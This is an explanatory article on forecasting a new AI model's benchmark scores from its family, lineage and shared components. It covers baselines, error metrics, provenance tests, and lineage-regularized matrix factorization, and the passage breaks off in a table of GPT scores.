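# Predicting a new AI model's benchmark scores from its model family and shared components

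## What is predicted, and from what information

Benchmark score prediction means estimating how well an AI model will do on a standard test before anyone has run that test on it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, and most scores are the percentage of items the model gets right. New models come out faster than testers can run every benchmark on them, so people who need a score often have to estimate it. Most new models descend from older ones or contain parts of them, and the older models usually have scores that can inform the estimate.

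### The score matrix

Forecasters collect known scores in a score matrix, a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. In the invented example below, Alder and Birch are product lines from two different developers, and Alder 3 was released this morning.

| Model | Charts | Maths | Photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 1 | 51 | 32 | 70 |
| Birch 1 | 45 | – | 67 |
| Alder 2 | 60 | 44 | 79 |
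| Alder 3 (new) | – | – | – |

Birch 1 is missing one score because nobody ran the maths test on it. Alder 3 has no scores, and the task is to predict every score in its row.

The tables of model scores used in research have fewer gaps than those found in practice. *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) ran 108 vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on 176 datasets, then hid some of the results and measured how well a program could restore them. *STAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 285 models and 28 benchmarks from the evaluation platform OpenCompass, with scores for about three quarters of the model-benchmark pairs. The shared database in IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* has more than 22,000 results, but they cover 2,200 benchmarks, an average of about ten each.

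### Three states of knowledge about a new model

In a *strict cold start*, the new model has no scores and the forecaster cannot run it. The forecaster has only the developer's description and any available information about related models.

With *query access*, the forecaster still has no scores but can send the model questions. This makes prediction much easier, because results on a small part of a test usually predict the rest. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested new agents (models that work through a task in many steps, using tools) only on tasks that 30 to 70% of earlier agents had solved. This cut the number of tasks by 44 to 70% and mostly preserved the ranking of agents. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead stopped each run once its outcome looked clear. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, this saved 26% of the steps,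 and the early predictions were correct 95% of the time. Both methods require the ability to run the model.

In the remaining case, the forecaster has *one or two published scores* for the new model. Even one helps a lot. If Alder's developer announces that Alder 3 scored 66 on Charts, Alder 3 is evidently better than Alder 2 at something, so the forecaster can raise the other two guesses.

Researchers often describe all of these tasks as predicting "new models" from "sparse" data, and the percentages they give can mislead. Zhao and colleagues hide 95% of their matrix at random, so each model keeps about nine known scores. Wang and colleagues hide 95% only in the rows of the newer models, which keep 1.4 scores each on average, while the older models keep all of theirs. Zhao and colleagues also test predictions for newly added models, but even the harder version of that test reveals 20% of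 those models' scores, which is dozens of results.

Both teams also ran strict cold starts and reported them separately. Zhao and colleagues found that knowing a model's family and components helped only slightly when the model had no scores. When the benchmark was new too, their method did worse than guessing the average. They argue that this situation is rare because models are usually released with some scores. That is fair for major launches, but less convincing for the many modified copies of open models that people upload with no test results.

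### Families, parents and predecessors

A *model family* is a set of models from one developer that share a design and training recipe but differ in size or version. A model's *lineage* is the record of the models it derives from, whether by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), other continued training, or merging the weights of several models. A new model's *parent* is the model whose weights it started from, and its *predecessor* is the previous release in the product line.

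A model's predecessor is often not its parent, though people tend to assume it is. In LLaVA, a family of open vision-language models, version 1.6 followed version 1.5, which used the language model Vicuna. Zhao and colleagues list one edition of 1.6 built on Vicuna and another built on Mistral, a language model from a different developer. The Mistral edition therefore did not get its language weights from version 1.5, and a forecaster who treated version 1.5 as its parent would be reasoning from the wrong language model.

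Family labels need care too. Zhao and colleagues assigned theirs by hand and put DeepSeek-VL2 under Qwen, another company's family. They also found that models in the LLaVA series did not have closely similar rankings of results across datasets, so a shared family name is weaker evidence of similar performance than it may seem.

A model with a new name may have the same weights as another model. Artificial Analysis (2026), a testing firm, explained at Claude Fable 5's launch that it and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, and the firm tested it with an older model, Opus 4.8, as a fallback. The same weights can therefore get different scores under two names. When developers do not publish a model's lineage, outsiders have to work it out from files and weights.

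### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical vision-language model consists of three networks connected in sequence. The *vision encoder* divides an image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. The *projector*, a much smaller network, converts those vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The *language backbone* is an ordinary language model that takes the converted image and the user's question and produces the answer.

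Developers seldom train all of these parts from scratch. They usually join an existing encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP, to an existing backbone with a new projector, then train the combination. A vision-language model can therefore have one parent model for vision and another for language. Some designs differ. In Zhao and colleagues' list, the Cambrian models combine four encoders, and Fuyu-8B has no separate encoder. The list also contains dozens of models from the Prismatic project, whose developers swapped encoders and backbones while keeping much else fixed, which makes these models useful for finding out what each part contributes.

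A *dense* model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on every token, which is a word or part of a word. A *mixture-of-experts* (MoE) model uses only some of its parameters on each token, selected by a router, so it has two sizes: total parameters and active parameters. For example, the name "Qwen3.8 2.4T A95B" in a ranking by Artificial Analysis appears to mean 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones.

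### Measuring a forecast, and what it has to beat

Suppose testers run Alder 3 and it scores 66, 58 and 80. A forecaster who copied Alder 2's row would have missed by 6, 14 and 1 points. The *mean absolute error* (MAE) is the average size of the misses, here 21/3 = 7 points. The *root mean square error* (RMSE) squares the misses, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives √((36 + 196 + 1)/3) ≈ 8.8 points. Squaring gives the large miss on maths more weight. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and a wide gap between them means that a few misses were much larger than the rest.

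An error of 7 points is hard to interpret without knowing how far off a simple guess would be, so two simple guesses serve as baselines. The *global mean* is the average of every known score in the matrix, which is 56 in the example. The *mean of means* is the average of the model's own mean, the benchmark's mean and the global mean.

The mean of means can give a crude prediction, as it does for Birch 1's missing maths score. Birch 1 averages 56 on the benchmarks it has scores for, the maths benchmark averages 38 and the global mean is 56, so the prediction is the mean of the three, 50. Both Alder models scored below 50 on maths, even though they beat Birch 1 on all the benchmarks it has scores for. Birch 1's average is inflated because it doesn't include the hard maths benchmark.

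Alder 3 has no average score of its own, so in a strict cold start the baseline is the midpoint of the benchmark mean and the global mean.

| Forecast for Alder 3 | Charts | Maths | Photos | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global mean | 56 | 56 | 56 | 12.0 | 15.1 |
| Midpoint of benchmark and global means | 54 | 47 | 64 | 13.0 | 13.2 |
| Copy of Alder 2 | 60 | 44 | 79 | 7.0 | 8.8 |
| *Actual result* | 66 | 58 | 80 | | |

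Of the two baselines, the global mean has the lower MAE and the midpoint has the lower RMSE, so it is worth checking which measure a researcher reports.

Simple averages can be hard to beat when few scores are known. Zhao and colleagues' main method is probabilistic matrix factorization (PMF), which gives each model and each benchmark a short hidden vector and multiplies the two to predict a score. With 80% of the score matrix visible, PMF missed accuracy scores by 5.1 points on average, compared with 14.8 for the global mean and 12.5 for the mean of means. With 5% visible, PMF's error rose to 18.0 points, and the mean of means did better at 15.0. In Wang and colleagues' test, where new models had one or two known scores, PMF had a mean absolute error of 8.2 and the mean of means 9.7, but their root-mean-square errors were nearly equal (12.8 and 12.9).

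These baselines differ slightly between teams. Wang and colleagues leave the global mean out of their mean of means. Zhao and colleagues' "global mean" cannot be a single constant, since a constant explains none of the variation in scores and theirs explains nearly half of it for accuracy. Presumably they first rescale each benchmark using its visible scores, which would let the baseline account for the benchmark's difficulty. A method's lead over the baselines in its own paper is therefore a safer guide than a comparison of its raw error with another paper's.

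Sometimes only the order of the models matters. *Rank correlation* measures how well the predicted order matches the true one, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). The commonest version, Spearman's, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (N(N² − 1)),

where N is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's predicted and true rank. Take the forecast of 54 for Alder 3 on Charts and leave the other models at their known scores. Alder 3 comes second, behind Alder 2, when it should come first. Two models are one place out, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Kendall's version counts pairs instead. Five of the six pairs are in the right order and one is not, which gives (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67.

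The forecast's ranking was respectable even though its scores were 12 points off. Ndzomga found the same gap between ranking and score accuracy on a larger scale. Depending on which agents were held out, the best rank correlations ranged from 0.90 to 0.96, while the forecasts explained between 54% and 90% of the variation in scores. Such forecasts are accurate enough for a buyer choosing between two models, but not for someone who must know whether a model clears a fixed threshold.

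Wang and colleagues report rank correlation on a different scale, (1 + ρ)/2 converted to a percentage. On this scale, chance is 50%, and their 92% for PMF corresponds to a ρ of about 0.85.

### Why not just run the test?

Running the test is often sensible for small open models and simple question sets. Zhao and colleagues estimate that running 50 benchmarks on a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 20 hours on one A100, a data-centre graphics chip, and about three times as long for video or for models that reason at length.

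Running frontier models on agent benchmarks is expensive. Shi and colleagues report that one pass over SWE-bench Verified costs $715 to $935 for three frontier models, and up to $2,270 for a version of the benchmark with images. A team tuning an agent may need dozens of passes. The cost also varies widely between models. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific agents, cost $3,272 to run on Claude Fable 5 and $44 on DeepSeek V4 Flash.

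Artificial Analysis' current index, an example of a broad test, has nine evaluations and takes roughly 6,250 attempts per model, based on the task counts and repeats in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1* reports that the model produced 110 million output tokens on the index. At the model's list price of $50 per million, the output alone costs about $5,500.

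*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that benchmarking has become more expensive overall even as the price of running models has fallen, probably because testers want better models, which are larger and reason for longer. Shortening the tests helps less than it used to. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), researchers can shrink ordinary question sets 100 to 200 times without disturbing the rankings, but agent benchmarks only 2 to 3.5 times. Running nine models once on each of nine benchmarks cost the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, about $40,000, and eight runs of each would cost around $320,000.

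Besides money, a model's availability and its developer's data rules can limit testing. Artificial Analysis (2026) noted that Claude Fable 5, the model at the top of its index in June 2026, was unavailable at the time. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the ARC Prize Foundation had declined to run its verified reasoning tests on the same model because Anthropic's data-retention rules would have exposed the foundation's private questions.

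Some decisions also come too early for testing. Wang and colleagues list buying computing capacity, deciding which regulatory class a model falls into, and drawing up a first shortlist of models. Even earlier, a developer has to decide whether a planned model is worth training, before there is anything to test.

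## Finding out what a new model descends from and contains

Forecasters need to know which models a new model is related to before they can use those models' scores to predict its own. Developers often publish this information in the model's documentation. When they don't, outsiders can sometimes identify the relatives by comparing the model's answers or weights with those of known models.

### What the documents record

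Most open models appear on Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files. The useful documents there vary in what information they contain and how reliable they are.

| Source | What it gives | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model card and its base-model tag | The parent or parents, and whether the model is a fine-tune or a merge | The uploader fills it in, sometimes vaguely or not at all |
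| Merge configuration file | The models that went into a merge | Many merged models come without one |
| Configuration file | The architecture and the layer sizes | Two models can share a design and no weights |
| Technical report | Training stages and the origin of components | Many models have none, and the developer chooses what goes in |

Model tags are the easiest source for a program to read. Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, used them to build a lineage graph for predicting scores. Their 2,934 models came from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. They identified the parents of fine-tuned models from the `base_model:finetune:` tag and the parents of merged models from the `base_model:merge:` tag, supplemented by the merge file where it existed. About 33% of the models were fine-tunes and 28% were merges. The other 39%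 were in a category that mixes true base models with models whose lineage is missing, so a blank tag does not show that a model has no parent. Coverage among all uploads is probably worse, because the team chose models that had at least some lineage data.

Lineage records can be incomplete even for well-known models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, looked up 305 models in Hugging Face's Model Tree, which displays these parent-child links, and found only 83 related pairs. Two popular models, Vicuna 7B v1.1 and Microsoft's Orca 2 13B, were absent from the tree. Their cards mention fine-tuning from Meta's Llama family but not the version, which a forecaster needs in order to start from the parent's scores.

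An open model's files nearly always include the architecture field, but it is weaker evidence of descent. Tamura and colleagues found 50 different entries in this field, including one for Qwen2 language models. A developer can adopt Qwen2's design, perhaps to reuse existing software, and still train every weight from scratch. A vision-language model's configuration file usually describes the vision encoder and the language backbone separately, which narrows down the possible components but may not identify the exact weights.

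Developers of closed models publish neither weights nor configuration files. They usually don't disclose the parameter count, most details of the training data, or whether a new version was trained from the old weights or from scratch. Sometimes they also don't disclose that a model derives from another company's model.

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes a coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users spotted references to Kimi, a model family from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and pressed Cursor to explain. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor had pretrained K2.5 further and applied heavy reinforcement learning, under an authorised commercial arrangement.

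After this disclosure, forecasters could test Composer 2's parent, Kimi K2.5, on any benchmark they liked, because its weights are open. Composer 2's predecessor, Composer 1.5, was a poor guide to its score on Cursor's internal coding benchmark. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 and Composer 1.5 scored 44.2, so a forecast that copied the predecessor's score would have been 17 points too low. Kimi K2.5 would still have been a loose guide, since only about a quarter of the final model's compute came from the base, according to Lee Robinson, a vice president at Cursor, as reported by eWeek. The disclosure was also useful for forecasting the next release, because Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5 too, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

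### PhyloLM: a family tree from short answers

If a model is available to query, its answers provide evidence of its origin. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) adapts a method that geneticists use to reconstruct how populations are related. It treats each prompt as a gene and each continuation that a model produces as a variant of that gene. Two models that tend to continue the same prompts in the same ways are probably related.

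The prompts are fragments of solutions from maths and coding datasets, cut off somewhere between the 20th and 100th characters. A prompt is useful only if some models finish it the same way and others finish it differently. Every model finishes "May the force be with" the same way, so that prompt can't distinguish between them.

The team settled on 128 prompts and sampled 32 continuations of each, which makes 4,096 queries per model. They compared only the first four characters of each continuation, because models split text into tokens differently and one model's single token may be two tokens for another. The share of samples in which a model gives a particular continuation is its probability P for that variant. The similarity of two models is then

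S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²),

with each sum running over all prompts and all variants. Suppose there is a single prompt, "The sky was". One model continues with "blue" in 24 of 32 samples and "grey" in 8, while another gives each word 16 times. The top of the fraction is 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the bottom is √(0.625 × 0.5) ≈ 0.56, so S ≈ 0.89. The distance between the models is −log S, here about 0.11. Identical habits give a distance of zero.

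A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the table of distances into a tree. When Yax and colleagues tried this on five descendants of the open model Mistral 7B, whose history was public, the maths prompts gave the correct tree. The coding prompts gave the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. In a larger run with 111 open and 45 closed models, most models were placed near the rest of their family.

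The tree does not show which models descend from which. The algorithms used to build it come from biology and assume that common ancestors are extinct, so they place Mistral 7B at the tip of a branch beside models derived from it. Models can also be close in the tree because they share training data. The OPT, Pythia and Falcon families partly overlapped, probably because models in all three were trained on versions of Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. Chat interfaces cause another problem by adding text around the user's prompt, so that models respond to slightly different prompts. Only 14 of the 45 closed models could be accessed without this added text.

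### From distances to scores

Yax and colleagues also tested whether the distances could predict benchmark scores. They compressed each model's similarities to the other models into 15 numbers and fitted a logistic regression to predict its score from them. To avoid predicting a model's score from those of its close relatives, they trained on all families but one and predicted the scores of the models in the remaining family. Across six benchmarks and both sets of prompts, the correlation between predicted and true scores averaged 0.68, and the predictions explained about 48% of the variance.

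That was a good result for a method that never grades an answer. But the 48% appears to be an average of squared correlations, so it shows that the method puts models in roughly the right order, not how many points off a typical forecast is. Within single families the method explained 52% of the variance, but some of those correlations were negative, and squaring makes them count as successes.

Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026), in *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, do report errors in points. They use earlier models' answers to the benchmark's own questions. A separate program turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning. Models with similar vectors get nearby positions on a map, and a regression predicts a new model's score from its position. They also left out whole model families. The table gives the mean absolute error on legal questions (LegalBench),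 medical questions (MedQA), translation (WMT-14) and maths problems (MATH).

| Forecast for the new model | LegalBench | MedQA | WMT-14 | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other models (no queries) | 9.3 | 13.1 | 4.9 | 23.4 |
| Map position from 1 query | 9.0 | 11.7 | 3.9 | 14.7 |
| Map position from 16 queries | 5.1 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 8.2 |
| Map position from 64 queries | 3.4 | 3.9 | 1.6 | 7.0 |
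| The model's own score on 64 questions | 4.8 | 4.3 | 2.0 | 3.9 |

A single ungraded answer cut the prediction error on MATH by more than a third, presumably because the way a model sets out a solution is a good clue to what kind of model it is. With 64 answers, however, grading them predicted the MATH score better than the map did. The supporting theory assumes that models with similar answers have similar scores, and that the collection contains a model close to the new one. The second assumption may fail for a model far ahead of all the others.

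In a strict cold start, this method can produce only the top row of the table. Without answers from the new model, it can't place the model on the map, so the forecast falls back to an average. PhyloLM has the same limitation, since it sends all 4,096 of its queries to the new model. Yax and colleagues estimate that it costs roughly a tenth as much as running MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions. But before release, or when the developer restricts access, a forecaster can't use either method and has to rely on documents.

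### Testing for a particular parent

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tests whether one model comes from another by comparing the suspected parent with control models that are clearly not ancestors. Distances alone do not settle the question, because there is no natural cut-off between "similar" and "derived".

The team sends the same random prompts to every model and counts how often each one's next token matches that of the model under investigation. If the suspected parent matches on 40% of prompts and the best control on 25%, the team uses a statistical test to check whether sampling luck could explain the gap. The suspected parent has to beat every control. Because making more comparisons raises the chance of a false match, the team sets a stricter standard for each one to keep the overall risk of a chance result at 5%.

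On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test used 3,000 prompts per model and found 80 to 90% of the true parent-child pairs (its recall). Of the parents it reported, 90 to 95% were correct (its precision). The true parent was the most similar model in 93% of cases in one collection and 89% in the other. Nikolić and colleagues later reached similar accuracy with about 500 prompts by choosing prompts on which the known models disagreed.

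Extra prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because the test picked up faint similarities between models that were not parent and child. Poorly chosen controls lowered precision much more. With only four random controls, it fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the more varied one. If a coding model's only controls are general chatbots, any other coding model will look like its parent.

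Merged models have several parents, and a model at the end of a chain of fine-tunes has several ancestors. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes a procedure that returns a set of likely ancestors. It checks whether any candidate is unusually close to the new model, moves the closest one into the set, and repeats until no remaining candidate is unusually close. In trials with 50 candidates and two true ancestors, the set contained both ancestors 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. A forecaster could use a set like this to base a merged model's predicted scores on those of both parents.

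Wu and colleagues' method, LLM DNA, is designed to identify any model's relatives without a list of controls. They convert a model's answers to 600 prompts into vectors, then compress these into a short list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether two models are related. It was right 92 to 93% of the time, compared with 74% for a classifier based on PhyloLM's distances and 59% for guessing that models from the same organisation are related. Each test used only about 33 pairs. The unrelated pairs were random, so the classifier may be less accurate on similar models that were developed independently. The method also suggested origins for the two models with vague cards, grouping Vicuna with the base Llama models and Orca 2 with the chat versions.

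All these error rates come from open models, and the two provenance tests used only models with at most 4 billion parameters. Nikolić and colleagues also assume that the developer isn't trying to hide anything. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a test with exact error control, based on the order of the parent model's training text. Usually only the parent's developer knows that order, and the test can require a lot of output from the suspected descendant.

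### Comparing the weights

The evidence can be much stronger when the weights are public. Each layer of a network has many hidden units, and their order is arbitrary because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up doing what, so unit 17 in one model would be expected to resemble unit 17 in another only if both models descend from the same starting weights.

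*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests whether two models are related. It pairs each unit in one model with its best match in the other, then uses Spearman's rank correlation to check whether the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models, the pairing is random. Among 21 models with the Llama 2 design, which make 210 pairs, the test identified all 69 related pairs. It still worked on Llemma, a maths model trained on a further 750 billion tokens. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, came from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

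Someone could defeat this version by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues' second test realigns the units before comparing them and also works across different architectures. It can also trace individual parts of a model. For example, it matched the layers of Llama 3.2-3B to the layers of the larger Llama 3.1-8B from which Meta had cut them. Neither test is meant to detect distillation, in which a model learns from another model's outputs but starts from its own weights.

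Some versions of the test need only the weight files, which helps when a model is downloadable but too large for the forecaster to run. A forecaster can't use them on a closed or unreleased model.

A simpler comparison of weights had large consequences in South Korea, where the government was funding five teams to build national AI models. Digital Today reports that the government's guidance ruled out models made by fine-tuning foreign ones. Around the turn of 2026, developers noticed that the vision encoder in Naver Cloud's entry, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, closely resembled one from Alibaba's Qwen family. *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* gives a cosine similarity above 99.5%. A score of 100% means that two lists of weights point in exactly the same direction, and independently trained layers usually score near zero. Several press reports name the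 source as "Qwen 2.4", while Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* identifies it as the encoder of Qwen 2.5-VL 32B.

Naver Cloud did not dispute the encoder's origin when it responded on 7 January. It told The Asia Business Daily that the encoder was a compatible tool which it could later replace with its own (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models*). On 15 January the science ministry eliminated the company, citing the encoder weights, according to Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026). SemiAnalysis adds that Naver had also used Qwen's audio encoder, but notes in Naver's defence that the encoders are separate networks.

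That distinction also matters for forecasting, because the finding identified a relative of HyperCLOVA X's vision component but did not show that its language backbone came from Qwen. The finding also applied only to that release. In June 2026, Naver announced its own vision encoder and a smaller HyperCLOVA X model in *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026), so a forecaster has to check the components again for each new model in the family.

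## Predicting from the parent model or the previous version

If a forecaster knows a new model's parent, the simplest prediction is that the new model will get its parent's score. The error is then the difference that fine-tuning made, which should be large for the abilities it targets and small for those it doesn't target.

### Averaging over relatives

A merged model has several parents, so there is no single score to copy. Tamura and colleagues handle this with a rule they call model lineage averaging, which works one question at a time. The predicted chance that a new model u answers question i correctly is the share of its relatives that did:

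ẑ(u,i) = (1/|N(u)|) × Σ z(v,i).

Here N(u) is the set of models that u derives from through a short chain of fine-tunes or merges, and z(v,i) is 1 if relative v answered question i correctly and 0 otherwise. The forecast for a whole benchmark is the mean of the relatives' scores. Suppose Alder 2 has two fine-tuned versions, Alder 2 Chat and Alder 2 Code, which scored 70 and 50 on a test. If someone merges them, the forecast for the merged model is 60. That may be too low, since merging sometimes preserves or improves on the parents' abilities.

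Averaging cannot distinguish between models with the same parent models. For example, it gives every model fine-tuned from Alder 2 alone the same forecast, however different their training data. This is a serious weakness, because a developer with twenty candidate fine-tunes usually wants to know which is best.

Sibling models, which are fine-tuned from the same parent, may help predict each other's scores. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared related models on Hugging Face and found that siblings resemble each other more than either resembles its parent. It compared the models' recorded traits, not their benchmark scores. If scores follow the same pattern, a forecaster should start from the parent's score and add the average change in its earlier fine-tunes. For example, if those gained an average of 8 points on a test, the next one probably will too. However, this method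 still predicts the same score for every new sibling.

### Adding lineage to matrix factorization

Tamura and colleagues' main method, lineage-regularized matrix factorization (LRMF), starts from ordinary matrix factorization and adds a penalty for placing related models far apart. It predicts single answers instead of benchmark scores. With m(u) as the hidden vector of model u and x(i) as that of question i, the predicted chance of a correct answer is

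ẑ(u,i) = σ(m(u) · x(i)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each vector be a single number. If a question has the value 2 and Alder 2 Chat has the value 0.4, the predicted chance is σ(2 × 0.4) = σ(0.8), or 69%.

Training adjusts the vectors to fit the answers already on record. The loss for each recorded answer is

−[z log ẑ + (1 − z) log(1 − ẑ)],

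which is small when the method gave a high probability to what actually happened. In the example, the loss is 0.37 if Alder 2 Chat answered correctly and 1.17 if it did not. The method averages this over all recorded answers, then adds a standard penalty that keeps the vectors short.

The lineage penalty is

½ Σ A(u,v) × ‖m(u) − m(v)‖²,

where A(u,v) is 1 if one of the two models derives directly from the other and 0 if not. The sum counts each pair twice, and the ½ corrects for that. A similar penalty on the questions pulls each one towards the 20 whose wording is most similar. Two weights set how strongly these penalties count against the fit to the answers.

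The same penalty has a compact matrix form, Tr(MᵀLM), in which the rows of M are the models' vectors. L is the graph Laplacian: each model's number of links on the diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere. For Alder 2 and its two fine-tunes, L is:

| | Alder 2 | Alder 2 Chat | Alder 2 Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Alder 2 Chat | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alder 2 Code | −1 | 0 | 1 |

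If the three models have the values 1.0, 0.4 and 1.4, the squared distances add up to (1.0 − 0.4)² + (1.0 − 1.4)² = 0.52. The matrix form gives 2(1.0)² + (0.4)² + (1.4)² − 2(1.0 × 0.4) − 2(1.0 × 1.4), which is also 0.52. The zeros between Chat and Code mean that the siblings affect each other only through their parent.

A model with many recorded answers can move away from its parent, because its answers count for more in the loss than the penalty does. A model with few answers stays close. For a model with no answers at all, only the penalties act on its vector. Setting their derivative to zero gives

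m(u) = λ Σ m(v) / (λk + μ),

where the sum runs over its k linked models, λ is the weight on lineage and μ is the weight on short vectors. When μ is small, this is just the average of the relatives' vectors. In a strict cold start, LRMF therefore has the same blind spot as simple averaging: two unscored fine-tunes with the same single parent and no descendants get identical forecasts. The one extra source of information is that links work in both directions, so a model can also borrow from scored models that derive from it.

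### How well lineage predicted scores

The team tested both methods on models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using six benchmarks totaling 21,065 questions. The comparison method was a neural network that received each model's architecture, parameter count and type (fine-tuned, merged or other). The first experiment used 143 models, all descended from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, and the second used the team's full collection, which included many designs and sizes. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual overall scores.

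| Method | Qwen2.5-7B descendants (18 test models) | Mixed models (200 test models) |
|---|---|---|
| LRMF | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Lineage averaging | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural baseline | 0.460 | 0.256 |

The first column covers only 18 test models, so the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.719 runs from about 0.38 to 0.89, and the interval around 0.367 runs from −0.12 to 0.71. LRMF is probably better than averaging within the Qwen family, but how much better is uncertain. The second column gives stronger evidence about the neural baseline, which clearly did worst. Tamura and colleagues suspect that the baseline relied too heavily on broad features such as the model's family, and so gave all the members of a family nearly the same score.

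Averaging did much better on the mixed models because they have many different parents. If one model descends from a strong parent and another from a weak one, copying the parents' scores ranks them correctly. Among the Qwen descendants, most of that information is missing, and the rest comes from differences between intermediate parents.

The results also varied by benchmark. Within the Qwen family, averaging had a correlation of 0.433 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.612 on MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories. Averaging beat LRMF on MuSR, but on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, its correlation was only 0.175, compared with 0.702 for LRMF. Tamura and colleagues' explanation is that fine-tuning and merging change specialised knowledge and hard reasoning only modestly but change instruction following a lot.

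Averaging failed on IFEval because some descendants gained much more than others. If every fine-tune had gained 10 points, averaging would have kept its correlation, because correlation ignores a shift that all the models share. The team did not report errors in points.

### Was it a cold start?

LRMF's result on IFEval would be surprising if the test models had no scores, since the method can barely distinguish between unscored siblings. But the test models may have had some. Tamura and colleagues sampled 1,000 questions for training and write that they ensured "each model solves all 1,000 instances", without mentioning an exception for the test models. If this included the test models, LRMF had graded answers to about 5% of the questions for every model it was predicting, which makes the experiment a test with query access rather than a strict cold start.

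The results also lack a needed comparison between LRMF and a model's raw score on 1,000 randomly chosen questions, which has a standard error of about 1.5 points. This simple estimate might well have matched LRMF. The team cites research in which 100 to 600 well-chosen questions were enough to predict a full score.

An appendix covers models that were absent from training. LRMF's lead over the other methods was larger for these models, particularly when the training models had few recorded answers. But the appendix reports these results only as curves of how well the method separates right answers from wrong ones, so it gives no figure for new models that can be compared with 0.719. The team recommends first running a new model on 50 to 100 questions, which again requires access to it.

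The size of the gain is also unclear. The abstract reports a gain of up to 7 to 10 percentage points of correlation over the baselines. In the overall results, LRMF beats the neural baseline by 26 points in the first experiment and 32 in the second, and beats averaging by 35 and 6. The introduction describes the 7 to 10 points as a gain over standard matrix factorization, but neither results table includes that method. Without that comparison, readers can't tell how much of LRMF's success comes from lineage and how much from factorization.

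One tuning result suggests that lineage may contribute little. When the team varied the weight on the lineage penalty from a billionth to a thousandth, accuracy on individual questions hardly changed. They take this as a sign of robustness, but a weight of a billionth almost switches the penalty off, so the result could equally mean that the method did not need the penalty, at least for models with answers of their own.

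LRMF also treats every link to a parent model the same, whether the new model was lightly fine-tuned or trained much further. Cursor's heavily retrained Composer 2 would have the same link to Kimi K2.5 as a lightly fine-tuned model.

### From one release to the next

Outsiders do not know the parent of most commercial models, so they have to start from the predecessor. The two obvious forecasts are *no change*, which copies the predecessor's score, and the *average past step*, which adds to that score the mean of all earlier changes in the product line.

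Testing these predictions fairly requires scores from the same set-up, including the same *harness*, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. The harness can matter as much as the model. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 74.6 to 82.7 when Anthropic changed the harness. When Epoch AI, a research organisation, upgraded its harness, environments and token limits in February 2026, scores improved so much that it now shows only the newer *SWE-bench Verified* results by default.

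The harness can also change how much a model's score improves from one version to the next. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives scores for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on a harder set of software tasks. Opus 4.6 scored 5.3 points higher than Opus 4.5 in the center's harness, but 1.8 points higher in Anthropic's reported scores.

The most useful single record is Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Vals AI, a testing firm, ran 88 model and harness combinations on the benchmark's 500 tasks before archiving it in September 2026, when top scores had come close to 100%. Nearly all the runs used the same minimal harness, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model nothing but a command line. These are the results for OpenAI's main GPT line, leaving out the smaller models and the Codex versions specialised for coding:

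| Release | Score | No change | Average past step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 69.0 | – | – |
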